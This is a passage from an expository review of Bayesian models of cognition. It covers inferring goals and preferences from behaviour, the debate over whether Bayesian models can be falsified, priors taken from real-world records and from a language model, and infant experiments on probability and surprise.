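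People who know what someone values can predict that person's behaviour in a new environment, where memorising their usual moves would help little. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, people playing a predator-prey game worked out the predators' preferences just by watching them move, then used this knowledge to collect rewards while avoiding danger. A Bayesian model that inferred the preferences from a map of the environment explained how they did it.

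### When people do not act efficiently

All these inferences depend on how efficient the observer expects the other person to be. In the example of the yard, changing *β* changes how much the woman's route reveals:

| *β* per metre | Goes round if heading for A | Goes round if heading for B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 40% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 12% | 86% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

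If she is wandering carelessly and the observer assumes a *β* of 2, the observer will become almost certain of A on very weak evidence. Assuming a low *β* avoids this but makes every step less informative. The fixed-goal model of Baker and colleagues could explain a detour only as carelessness, so it fitted best with a low *β*, which made it slow to respond when an alien clearly turned towards a different goal.

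Mistaken beliefs cause a different error. Baker and colleagues' model assumes that the agent knows the whole maze. If the woman wants door B but has not noticed the gap, she will go round the wall, and the model will give A the higher probability. A model can reduce this error by inferring her beliefs together with her goal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she has missed the gap, in which case she is certain to go round. The probability of going round is then 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 = 81% if she wants A and 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 = 38% if she wants B. When she goes round, the posterior for A is now 68% instead of 86%, and the probability that she has missed the gap rises from 30% to 50%.

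Baker and colleagues only sketched this extension, but later models include beliefs. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning can closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and intelligence. People can also be wrong about their own tastes. For example, someone might cross town for a dish and then leave most of it. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues therefore assume that people maximise *expected* utility, which depends on how rewarding they think something will be.

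It is hard to tell a bias from a preference. If a man who wants to give up smoking buys cigarettes whenever he passes a shop, a model that assumes efficient action will infer that he would rather smoke. A modeller can add temptation to the planning model, but the purchases will then fit either a strong liking for cigarettes or a weaker liking with strong temptation. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* acknowledges a similar limit: its model finds rewards that explain the observed choices, but these may not be the true ones. Other behaviour can help distinguish the two explanations. If the man takes a longer way home to avoid the shop, he probably expects to give in if he passes it and would rather not.

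People may also change how they act because someone is watching. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* describes house buyers who pretend not to be interested so they can get a better deal, and sellers who respond by sticking to their price. In its model, each agent can reason about what the other will infer. Agents that only try to maximise their reward learn to send misleading signals and to distrust the signals they receive. A seller who assumed that buyers always act on their preferences would believe the buyer was not interested and lower the price.

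## Whether the assumptions behind a good fit can be checked

Several of the models described so far can absorb an awkward result if the modeller changes an assumption. Bass and colleagues explained the conjunction fallacy by leaving a cannonball out of some simulations, and defenders of the ideal observer can suppose that people want to finish quickly as well as be accurate. Between 2011 and 2013, critics of Bayesian models built a general argument on this flexibility:

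1. A modeller can choose the prior and the likelihood after seeing how people behaved.
2. Some choice of prior and likelihood will fit almost any behaviour.
3. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people reason rationally.

*Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), by Maarten Speekenbrink and David Shanks, sketches a proof that some choice of assumptions will fit almost any behaviour. The two bags of poker chips show how such a proof can work. Someone draws one chip and says how likely it is that the bag is A, in which 70% of the chips are red. The correct answers are 70% after a red chip and 30% after a blue one, but this person answers 20% and 80%. Suppose the person expects red and blue equally often. The probability of bag A together with a red chip is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and that of bag A together with a blue chip is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. These add up to a prior of 0.5 for A, so the likelihood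 of red under A is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 20%. With those numbers, Bayes' rule gives exactly the person's answers, so the person counts as perfectly rational but mistaken about what is in the bags.

It is harder to find assumptions that make a person's answers Bayesian when the same assumptions have to cover more answers. A cautious person who says 60% after one red chip might believe that the bags are 60% and 40% red. That belief implies an answer of 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, after two red chips. If the person says 62%, the modeller has to add another assumption, perhaps that the person doubts the draws are independent. A Bayesian's belief after one chip must equal the average of the beliefs that might follow the second chip, weighted by how probable each colour is. So if a person's belief in A would rise whatever the colour of the second chip, no prior or likelihood can make that person's answers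 consistent with Bayes' rule.

So the argument is stronger for some models than for others. Its strength depends on how many answers the assumptions cover, and on whether anything besides those answers determined the assumptions.

### What the critics objected to

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) object mainly to the neglect of psychological and neural mechanisms in research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compare this research with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside, and with evolutionary psychology, which also relied on assumptions of optimality. Such models lack two sources of constraint, because modellers use little of the available data on mental processes and seldom measure the environment.

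Jones and Love call Bayesian inference "conceptually trivial". A model's substantial claims are in its hypotheses and in the algorithm that approximates the inference, but readers often cannot tell which parts are claims about the mind and which are programming conveniences. In Tenenbaum's number game, for example, the prior is split equally between mathematical sets and runs of numbers, which could be a claim about people or just a convenient round figure. Jones and Love also complain that researchers rarely compare several Bayesian models of the same task. They want to keep Bayesian models but develop them together with theories of mechanism.

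Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian just-so stories in cognitive psychology and neuroscience*, argue that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable. They also argue that simpler theories usually predict the data as well, and that non-Bayesian approaches are more promising. They use "just-so story", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, to mean a mathematical analysis that can explain almost any behaviour as optimal.

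Bowers and Davis also question the starting point of rational analysis. Many features of a mind come from its biology, its evolutionary history and the way it processes information, and have nothing to do with the problem it is solving. The blind spot in the human eye, for example, exists because the optic nerve leaves through the retina, and nobody could derive it from the problem of seeing. They think evolution produces solutions that are good enough, whereas Bayesian theorists appear to expect solutions close to the best.

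In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* (2013), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis use case studies to identify selective reporting in the choice of both tasks and models. Researchers may report the tasks on which people look rational and leave out similar ones on which they do not. For instance, people judge fairly well whether a tower is stable, but many expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving.

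Model selection includes the choice of a decision rule, which turns a posterior into an answer. Suppose the posterior gives one of two options a probability of two thirds. That option will be chosen by 100% of people if everyone picks the more probable option, and by 67% if each person samples from the posterior. A common compromise raises both probabilities to a power *k* and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 80% when *k* is 2 and 89% when *k* is 3. A modeller who can set *k* after seeing the data can therefore match any figure from 50% to 100% with the same posterior. Marcus and Davis found that published models used different decision rules, and argued that some of the models' successes depended on that choice.

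### The replies

Nick Chater, Noah Goodman and colleagues replied to Jones and Love in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011). They agreed that the criticisms would be a necessary corrective if anyone held the position under attack, but denied that anyone did. They said that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and representations, attend to the structure of the environment and compare models. They therefore accepted the critics' standard and disputed only whether the field was meeting it. The field's record up to then was uneven. Ernst and Banks had measured the reliability of sight and touch before testing their prediction, but Weiss and colleagues had assumed a prior for slow movement without measuring how fast things move.

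In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argued that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not tested the framework against specific alternatives. The second complaint is fair, because a framework that permits many models is hard to refute by itself. Neural networks are just as flexible. By Bowers and Davis's account, Griffiths and colleagues also conceded that Bayesian researchers rarely claim that performance is near optimal, and that few if any believe the brain carries out Bayesian computations. The models are tools for explaining why a behaviour makes sense given the problem.

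Bowers and Davis replied that many Bayesian papers do appear to claim optimality, and that without this claim it is not always clear what the explanation is. Their example was the Bayesian Reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognise written words. They have a point. If a model's fit is not supposed to show that people are rational, the argument at the start of this section no longer applies, but the modeller must then explain what the fit does show.

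Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and robust* (2015). They granted that the individual points were useful to consider but saw no systematic problem in them. They viewed a probabilistic model as an explicit hypothesis that should be judged by its predictions, like any other, and that need not imply people are optimal.

None of these replies defends choosing a prior only to fit the data. The dispute is therefore partly about how often modellers have some other basis for their priors, and the best evidence comes from studies in which the prior came from a source other than the data being fitted.

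### Everyday predictions

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal predictions in everyday cognition*, asked people to predict quantities such as a film's total earnings, given what it had earned so far. The true distribution of film earnings is on record, so the researchers could use it as the prior.

Let *t* be the amount so far and *T* the total. If the person is equally likely to come across the film at any point in its earnings, the likelihood of *t* is 1/*T* for any total of at least *t*, and zero for smaller totals. Film earnings roughly follow a power law, in which the prior probability of a total is proportional to *T*^(−*γ*). A few films earn enormous sums and most earn little. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives a posterior proportional to *T*^(−(*γ*+1)), and adding up the part of it above some value *x* gives

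P(*T* > *x* | *t*) = (*t*/*x*)^*γ*

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the best guess to be the median of the posterior, which is as likely to be too low as too high. Setting the probability to one half gives

best guess = 2^(1/*γ*) × *t*

If *γ* is 1.5, the multiplier is about 1.59, so a film that has taken $40 million should end up at about $63 million, and one that has taken $4 million at about $6.3 million. If *γ* is 3, the multiplier falls to 1.26.

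Other priors call for other kinds of guess:

| Shape of the prior | Examples | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Film earnings, lengths of poems | Multiply the amount so far by a constant |
| Bell curve | Life spans, running times of films | Stay near the average until the amount so far approaches it, then add a little |
| Erlang, proportional to *T* × e^(−*T*/*β*) | Reigns of pharaohs, terms in the US House of Representatives | Add a constant, about 0.69*β* |

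The constant in the last row follows from the same steps. Multiplying the prior by 1/*T* leaves e^(−*T*/*β*), and half the area under that curve beyond *t* lies between *t* and *t* + *β* × ln 2.

The researchers put such questions to 350 students and compared the median answers with the predictions. For most of the quantities, the answers were close to the predictions, and they followed the right shape in each case. Someone who doubled every number, or added a fixed amount to it, would have failed on most of the questions. For the pharaohs' reigns, the answers had the right shape but were too high, as they would be if people knew roughly how reigns vary but overestimated the average. There were no records of time spent on hold on the telephone, so the answers to that question could not test the model and could only show what prior people might have.

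Taking priors from historical records answers much of the complaint that priors are arbitrary, since the researchers could not adjust the records. They still assumed the likelihood and the use of the median. The records are also only a stand-in for experience, because the films a student has heard of are not a random sample of the films in a database.

### One well-informed person or an ignorant crowd

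Each student answered only once about each quantity, so the data show a close match only for the group as a whole. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) argued in *Optimal predictions in everyday cognition: The wisdom of individuals or crowds?* that this match doesn't require any one person to know the distribution. In their model, each person remembers a few instances and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the amount so far. If a film has taken $50 million, someone who remembers films that took $60 million and $300 million will predict $60 million, and someone who remembers $45 million and $90 million will predict $90 million. Each answer is crude, but the remembered instances come from the real distribution, so the median of many answers tracks it. Mozer and colleagues found that two instances per person were enough to reproduce the group's accuracy, and that the spread of people's answers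 fitted this account better than one in which everybody knows the true prior.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, devised an experiment in which the two accounts make different predictions about a single person. They used iterated learning, in which a person's answer on one trial determines the question on the next. If someone predicts a total of $150 million for a film, the next film question uses an amount picked at random between zero and $150 million.

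Suppose the person remembers only two films, which took $20 million and $150 million. When first asked about a film that has taken $100 million so far, the person predicts a total of $150 million. On each later trial, there is a 13% chance that the new amount is below $20 million. Once that happens, the person answers $20 million, and keeps giving that answer because every later amount is also below $20 million. If the person instead knows the whole distribution and samples each answer from the posterior, the procedure alternates between drawing an amount given a total and drawing a total given an amount, which is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. After enough trials, the distribution of the person's answers matches their prior.

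The answers in the experiment stayed widely spread, much like the real distributions, which contradicts the two-instance account. A person who remembers dozens of instances might still pass this test, but would then know a good deal about the distribution.

The result depends on people sampling their answers from the posterior. If someone always gave the posterior median instead, with a power-law prior and a *γ* of 1.5, each answer would typically be about 40% smaller than the one before, and the series would shrink towards zero. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's results are compatible with sampling, because the median of many people's samples from a posterior is close to the posterior's own median. Mozer and colleagues are therefore still right that the group's median can be a better prediction than a typical member's answer, even if individuals know the distribution well.

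### Memory and what comes up again

Anderson's rational analysis of memory had relied on library loans. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the environment in memory*, used records closer to daily life: words in *New York Times* headlines, words that adults spoke to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. For each word or sender, they recorded when it had appeared over a period of time and whether it appeared again just after that period.

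Items were more likely to recur if they had appeared often, and less likely if they had not appeared for a long time. The odds fell roughly as a power function of the time since the last appearance. For example, if the odds are 1 to 10 after ten days and halve with every doubling of the delay, they are 1 to 20 after twenty days and 1 to 100 after a hundred. If they halved every ten days instead, they would be about 1 to 5,000 after a hundred days. Forgetting in experiments follows a similar curve, rapid at first and very slow later. The records also showed a pattern like the spacing effect, in which people remember material longer if they study it at intervals. Words whose appearances were spread out were more likely to turn up again after a long gap than words that had appeared in a burst.

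All three records came from sources unrelated to memory experiments, and each could have shown a different pattern, so they support the theory better than a curve chosen to fit recall would. But the match is mostly in the shape of the curves, which can mislead in the way Mozer and colleagues described. If each person forgets exponentially but at a different rate, the average over people can look like a power function.

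Human memory may also have helped to produce the records. An editor who remembers last week's story is more likely to run a follow-up, and people write to correspondents they have recently had in mind. The statistics would then resemble memory partly because memory shaped them. This would be less of a problem for the claim that memory suits its environment, which does include other people's headlines and letters, than for the claim that the environment came first and memory adapted to it.

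### Priors from a language model

Researchers can count words in headlines, but there is no obvious archive of all the relationships between quantities that a person meets in life. Lucas and colleagues, who built a Bayesian model of how people learn such relationships, thought it unrealistic to measure which ones are common, and set the prior by hand. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead. They asked Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, for pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for 20 plausible pairs of values for each. This gave them about 10,000 small learning tasks. They generated similar collections of tasks for sorting items into categories and for choosing between two options.

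They then trained a neural network on each collection by meta-learning, so that it approximated Bayesian inference with a prior that matched the tasks. The training data included no human answers. About 75% of the generated relationships were straight lines, mostly rising and passing near zero, and the trained network had the corresponding biases. Like people, it learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and straight lines more easily than waves.

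One of the 15 experiments used drawings by 177 people who had looked at scatter plots and sketched the curve they thought lay behind the points. Jagadish and colleagues compared their network with one trained on the prior that Lucas and colleagues had set by hand. The table gives the average squared difference from people's curves.

| Source of the prior | Within the range of the points | Beyond the range |
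|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the language model | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Set by hand | 0.026 | 0.042 |

The gap is widest beyond the points, where the data say least and the prior matters most.

In category learning, six classic types of problem had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people. In a repeat of that study, the network was the best account of an estimated 43% of participants, only slightly more than the 41% best described by Anderson's much older rational model of categories. The network did better with choices between two options, where it best described an estimated 73% of people in one experiment and 63% in another. Like people, it relied on a single attribute, weighted all attributes equally or weighted them by importance, depending on the kind of task. Little of this shifting can be credited to the language model, because the researchers' prompts had specified the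 structure of the tasks and a network with a hand-built prior shifted in the same way.

The researchers still had some of the freedom that Marcus and Davis complained about. To simulate category learning, they used human data to fit a parameter that controls how consistently the network picks its preferred answer. The parameter was 0.4 for the six types of problem, 0.9 for a study of how people classify new items, and 0.09 on average for a third study. They also chose Claude partly because it did well in their preliminary analyses.

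It is harder to check whether a prior taken from human text is independent of human judgement. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's film earnings came from ticket sales, but the pairs of calories and weights came from a language model trained on what people have written, so they may record what people believe about calories and weight. If writers tend to describe the world as more regular than it is, the language model will generate pairs that fall neatly on rising lines, the network will learn a prior that favours such lines, and its answers will match those of people who share the writers' belief. The prompts give another reason to doubt the prior's independence, because they described a psychologist who wanted to run an experiment on function learning and specified that one quantity should be predictable from the other. The language model's training text may well have included accounts of such experiments.

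Jagadish and colleagues checked the generated tasks against real data, comparing the relationships with 60 datasets and the categories with 28. The generated categories resembled the real ones in how noisy they were, how strongly their features were correlated, how few features mattered and how often a straight boundary separated the groups. They also found that when language models were asked to do the experiments directly, they predicted people's responses less well than the network did, so the network's success does not come simply from a language model's ability to imitate participants. But the checks cover broad statistics, and people collected the real datasets because they expected to find a relationship worth recording. The researchers also acknowledge that limits on human thinking may already be embedded in the text.

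A more decisive test would train one network on the tasks generated by the language model and another of the same kind on instrument readings of the same quantities, then give both networks and a group of people the problems on which the two priors disagree. If people's answers were closer to those of the network trained on instrument readings, that would be evidence that people are adapted to the world. If they were closer to the other network's, the language model would have described people's beliefs well, which is useful for predicting people but is little evidence of whether their beliefs are well founded.

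## Experiments with infants and young children

An adult's prior may reflect decades of experience, including reading. Infants have only a few months of experience and can barely follow speech, so their expectations give clues about which inductive biases people start with and which they acquire early. Infants cannot rate probabilities or explain their answers, so researchers infer their expectations from where they look and what they reach for.

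### Looking and choosing

In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant watches similar events several times on a small stage or screen. The researcher then shows two new outcomes on separate trials, one that fits an expectation the infant is thought to have and one that violates it. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for a set time, often two seconds. If infants look longer at the violating outcome, the researcher concludes that they did not expect it.

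This conclusion assumes that the infants followed and remembered the earlier events, that surprise makes infants keep looking instead of turning away, and that nothing else about the unexpected outcome, such as a bolder pattern, held their attention. Even if all this is true, a long look may show only that an outcome seemed odd once it had happened. Cesana-Arlotti, Téglás and Bonatti (2012), in *The Probable and the Possible at 12 Months*, point out that infants may be surprised by one outcome without having predicted the other.

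Researchers can rule out some of the alternatives by making the expected outcome less familiar than the unexpected one. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, describe an experiment in which infants repeatedly watch a character jump over a barrier to reach a goal. The barrier then changes so that the character no longer needs to jump so high. The character either takes a new, efficient path or repeats the old jump. If infants simply preferred new sights, they would look longer at the new path, but they look longer at the needless jump. They seem to expect efficient action, as adults do when they infer a goal from a path.

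Infants who can crawl or reach can also choose between two objects. A choice is easier to interpret than a look, but an infant usually makes only one or a few choices, and may simply prefer the object on the left.

### From a sample to a population

In 2008 Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia reported six experiments on whether 8-month-olds expect a random sample to resemble the population it comes from. Bownds (2008), in *8-month-old infants use intuitive statistics*, reprints their description of one experiment. The infants saw an open box that held mostly red ping-pong balls on some trials and mostly white ones on others. The experimenter then brought out a closed box, shook it, shut her eyes and took out five balls, either four red and one white or the reverse. Finally she opened the box. Infants looked for an average of 9.9 seconds when the box did not match the sample and 7.5 seconds when it did.

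The mostly red box held nine red balls for every white one. A sample of five balls from it has about a 33% chance of being four red and one white, and about a 0.05% chance of being four white and one red. If both kinds of box are equally probable beforehand, a sample of four red and one white favours the mostly red box by 729 to 1 (9³). The infants' looking times differed in the predicted direction, but they do not show that the infants judged the odds to be close to that large.

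Infants might also look longer simply because a mostly white sample next to a mostly red box is more interesting to look at. Xu and Garcia tested this by having the experimenter take the balls from her pocket instead of the box. The final displays were the same as before, but the infants had no reason to expect the balls to match the box, and they looked at both displays for about the same time.

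When Xu and Garcia repeated the procedure with 6-month-olds, the infants looked longer at samples that did not match the box even when the balls came from the pocket. Denison, Reed and Xu (2012), in *The emergence of probabilistic reasoning in very young infants*, therefore kept two boxes on the stage, one with four pink balls for every yellow one and one with the opposite ratio, and drew the sample from one of them. The boxes in every display contained the same overall mixture of colours, so whether a sample was probable depended only on which box it came from.

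Sixteen 6-month-olds looked at the improbable sample for an average of 8.6 seconds and at the probable one for 6.0. Sixteen infants aged four and a half months showed no reliable difference (6.1 and 7.5 seconds). Denison and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges at around six months. But the younger infants had spent more time looking at the wrong box while the experimenter drew the balls, so they may have missed where the sample came from. The result for the older group also rests on few infants. Twelve of the 16 looked longer at the improbable sample. At least 12 would do so by chance about 4% of the time, and at least 11 about 11% of the time.

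### Choosing between two jars

Stephanie Denison and Fei Xu also tested whether infants act on such expectations. They first found which of two lollipop colours each infant preferred. The infants, aged 12 to 14 months, then saw two jars, one with 40 lollipops of the preferred colour and 10 of the other, and one with the numbers reversed. The experimenter took one lollipop from each jar, hiding its colour, and put the two in separate cups. Infants tended to go to the cup with the lollipop from the jar that had more of their preferred colour.

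Infants could also have succeeded by choosing the jar with more lollipops of the preferred colour, regardless of proportion, because the better jar held 40 and the other held 10. Denison and Xu reported in 2014 that infants of 10 to 12 months still followed the proportion when choosing by number would no longer have led them to the better jar. Other researchers have not found this. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* reported that 17 of 34 infants and 18 of 34 preschoolers chose the cup from the more favourable population, which is consistent with guessing. In a baseline condition, 24 of 34 preschoolers chose correctly but only 18 of 31 infants did. The preschoolers' failure is therefore stronger evidence of difficulty with proportions than the infants', because the infants did not reliably succeed at the baseline either.

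Some infants choose the wrong cup even in the successful experiments. *A Computational Model of Infant Learning and Reasoning with Probabilities* (2021) explains this with neural networks that learn the proportions from examples and a process that draws samples from what they have learned. If an infant thinks of one lollipop of the preferred colour and asks which jar it came from, the answer will be the better jar 80% of the time, because that jar holds 40 of the 50 lollipops of that colour. The infant will choose wrongly the other 20% of the time, even after learning the proportions correctly. This account needs no explicit calculation with Bayes' rule, but the choices alone cannot distinguish it from a theory in which infants choose wrongly only when they are distracted.

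### Predicting which object will leave

In an experiment published in 2007, Ernő Téglás and colleagues tested whether infants can predict an event they have never seen, when they can't rely on remembering what usually happens. Twelve-month-olds watched three identical objects and one different object bounce around in a container with an opening at the bottom. A cover hid the objects, one left through the opening, and the cover disappeared. Infants looked longer when the different object had left.

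The infants may have just liked looking at the odd object, so in another version of the experiment, a bar across the container kept the three identical objects away from the exit. Infants now looked longer when one of those three came out, which should have been impossible. They could not have learned from the introductory scenes that the more common kind of object usually leaves, because those scenes contained two kinds in equal numbers.

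*Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference* (Téglás, Vul and colleagues, 2011) varied how far each object was from the exit and how long the cover stayed in place. After a very short time, only an object already near the exit could have left. After a long time, the objects have mixed and each is equally likely to leave first, so the probability is 75% for the common kind and 25% for the odd one. At intermediate times, both the starting distances and the number of objects of each kind matter. If an object that started near the exit is three times as likely to leave first as one that started far away, an odd object near the exit has the same chance as three common ones far from it together.

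The infants' looking times changed accordingly:

| Time covered | What affected how long infants looked |
|---|---|
| 0.04 seconds | Distance from the exit |
| 1 second | Distance and number of each kind |
| 2 seconds | Number of each kind |

The researchers' model simulates many possible paths for the objects and counts how often each kind leaves first. It predicts that looking time falls linearly as the outcome becomes more probable. According to MIT News, the model accurately predicted looking times across a dozen scenarios. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015), which is otherwise critical of simulation theories, calls the fit "astonishingly precise". It also notes that the model's objects move at random, except that they can leave only through the opening. This simulation is much cruder than the physics engine that Battaglia and colleagues used to explain adults'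 judgements of towers.

The model's fit to looking times does not prove that infants run simulations. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiments, report that the model predicts looking times just as well with four simulated runs as with several thousand. They suspect that infants mentally list the ways a scene could continue and compare how many lead to each outcome. Their evidence includes a scene with one ball in a box that has three holes on one side and one on the other. Infants looked longer when the ball left through the single hole. With the container of four objects, an infant could treat the object that left as a sample from a population, but this box contains only one ball. Listing possibilities is unlikely to explain success with jars of 50 lollipops, however, so infants may use more than one method.

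### Attention to moderately surprising events

These experiments all rely on the assumption that infants look longer at less probable events. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) found in *The Goldilocks Effect* that this depends on how improbable the event is. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven and eight months watched a screen rise and fall in front of a box. Each time the screen rose, it revealed either a toy or nothing. When the infant looked away for one second, the sequence ended and a new one began, with a different toy that had a different probability of appearing.

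The model predicts the next event from the number of times each event has occurred so far. It starts with a prior that treats the events as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary occurrence of each. If event *i* has occurred *c* times in *N* reveals, and *K* different events are possible, then

P(next event is *i*) = (*c* + 1) ÷ (*N* + *K*)

The surprise of an event is −log₂ P, measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. With a toy that is either present or absent, *K* is 2, and the model gives these values:

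| Seen so far | Next event | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy 10 times | Toy | 92% | 0.13 bits |
| Toy 4 times | Toy | 83% | 0.26 bits |
| Toy 3 times, nothing twice | Nothing | 43% | 1.22 bits |
| Toy 4 times | Nothing | 17% | 2.58 bits |
| Toy 10 times | Nothing | 8% | 3.58 bits |

Kidd and colleagues predicted that infants would be most likely to look away when surprise was very low or very high. The data followed this U-shaped curve, and infants were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, close to the middle row of the table. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting attention on events that are too predictable to teach them anything or too surprising to make sense of.

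The effect was small in this experiment. Infants were only about 5% more likely to look away from an event one standard deviation more or less surprising than average, and the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The analysis also did not account for each infant contributing many trials, an omission that tends to make evidence look stronger than it is. A second experiment, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes, gives better support. When the model predicted each event from the one just before it, the increase was about 43%.

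The U-shaped curve makes other looking-time studies harder to interpret. If two events are both fairly predictable, infants should look longer at the more surprising one, but if both are very surprising, they should look longer at the less surprising one. A sample of four white balls from a mostly red box has a surprise of about 11 bits, so it should have made Xu and Garcia's infants lose interest. The two results may be compatible, because Kidd and colleagues recorded when infants gave up on a continuing sequence, whereas Xu and Garcia recorded how long infants inspected a single final display. But researchers must work out where each event falls on the curve before they can use it to predict looking times.

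### Learning which evidence to ignore

An event can be surprising without teaching the learner much, as when a coin that has landed heads about half the time lands heads again. Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues (2023), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, therefore measured how much each event should change a learner's predictions. They analysed data from 73 infants, some of it from an earlier study. The infants watched up to 16 sequences of 15 trials. On each trial, a shape appeared in the middle of the screen and then in one of four corners. In each sequence, the shape appeared most often in one particular corner, on 60%, 80% or 100% of trials.

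The model again starts by giving each location a probability of 25%. After one appearance in the top left, the probability for that corner rises to 2/5, or 40%. After ten appearances there, it is 11/14, or 79%, and an eleventh raises it only to 80%. Poli and colleagues calculate information gain with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By this measure, the first appearance provides nearly 90 times as much information as the eleventh.

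Early trials in a sequence were usually the most useful, and an infant who noticed this could learn to pay less attention to later ones. The researchers fitted a model to how quickly infants looked at the new location, how long they stayed there and whether they looked away from the screen. The model allowed the weight of late evidence to change from one sequence to the next. As the experiment went on, infants gave less and less weight to late evidence but no more weight to early evidence. Near the start of a sequence, they also became quicker to look at the predictable corner, so they seemed to be learning faster.

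Tiredness or boredom could produce a similar pattern, since either can make infants lose interest late in a sequence. Poli and colleagues included general changes in attention in their model and still found the effect. However, every infant saw the sequences in the same order, beginning with a completely predictable one, and infants watched only seven on average. Those who continued watching may have differed from those who stopped. The researchers suggest testing sequences in which the most useful evidence comes in the middle. Infants who have learned where the information is should then pay most attention there, a pattern that boredom would not produce.

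### How reliable are these results?

Infants tire quickly, cry and fall asleep, so samples are small and the data are noisy. Kunin and colleagues combined 76 looking-time studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a standardised effect of 0.29. They looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 studies. They also looked, on average, about 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event that was visually new than at the last familiar one, an effect of 0.24.

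The same data bear on the objection that infants respond only to new sights. If novelty and surprise affected looking through the same process, whatever strengthened one effect should have strengthened the other. Infants who lost interest quickly in the repeated events looked longer than other infants at visually new events, but not at unexpected ones. This is good evidence that surprise has its own effect on looking, at least in experiments on solid objects and on people's or characters' goals. The analysis did not include experiments on samples and populations, so it does not show how reliable those are.

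An average effect can be real even when most individual studies are too small to detect it. These studies had about 25 infants each. If differences between an infant's two looking times vary about as much as the looking times themselves, a study of that size has roughly a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, and it would need about 95 infants to have an 80% chance. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. Denison and colleagues found an effect of 0.68 for 6-month-olds, more than twice the average that Kunin and colleagues found.

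Journals may also be less likely to publish studies with weak or negative results. Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. One test suggested that small studies of this kind were missing, while another showed no sign of a problem. Two methods of correcting for missing studies reduced the effect of surprise to 0.23 and 0.17, both still above zero.

In a famous 1996 study, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played 8-month-olds two minutes of continuous artificial speech made up of four three-syllable words. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, but the last syllable of a word could be followed by any of three others. The infants later listened longer to sequences that crossed a word boundary than to the words themselves, which suggested that they had found the words by tracking these probabilities. *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*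 (2017), a meta-analysis of later studies by Alexis Black and Christina Bergmann, found a small effect in studies that closely followed the original, but no significant effect across all studies in which infants could use such probabilities. Infants may be able to find words this way in simple conditions, but the pooled evidence only weakly supports the idea that they rely on it to learn a language.

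Total looking time may sometimes be too crude a measure. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, 19 infants saw a red or yellow ball drawn from a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. They looked at the whole scene for about the same time even when the draw was impossible. Eye-tracking data did show a difference in which parts of the scene they looked at. The infants may have noticed the impossible draw, but an analysis with many possible regions and time periods is also more likely to find a difference by chance.

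Large experiments across many laboratories avoid several of these problems. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated a well-known choice experiment in 37 laboratories (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2025). Infants aged about 5 to 10 months watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push the climber down, then chose between the two. Nearly all infants in the original study chose the helper. The replication analysed 567 infants, and about 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper. The experiment tested preferences, so it does not refute the findings on probability, but it shows that a striking result from a small infant sample can disappear in a large one, even when the measure is a clear choice.

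### The blicket detector

Children of three or four can answer questions, so researchers can ask them directly what causes what. Many studies use a blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when objects the experimenter calls "blickets" are placed on it. Objects that look different can all be blickets, so children have to use the box's response to identify them.

Suppose a third of all objects are blickets, a single blicket always sets off the machine, and nothing else does. A child sees objects A and B set it off together, and then sees A set it off alone. There are four possibilities:

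| A | B | Before any test | After A and B together | After A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blicket | Blicket | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Blicket | Not | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Not | Blicket | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Not | Not | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |

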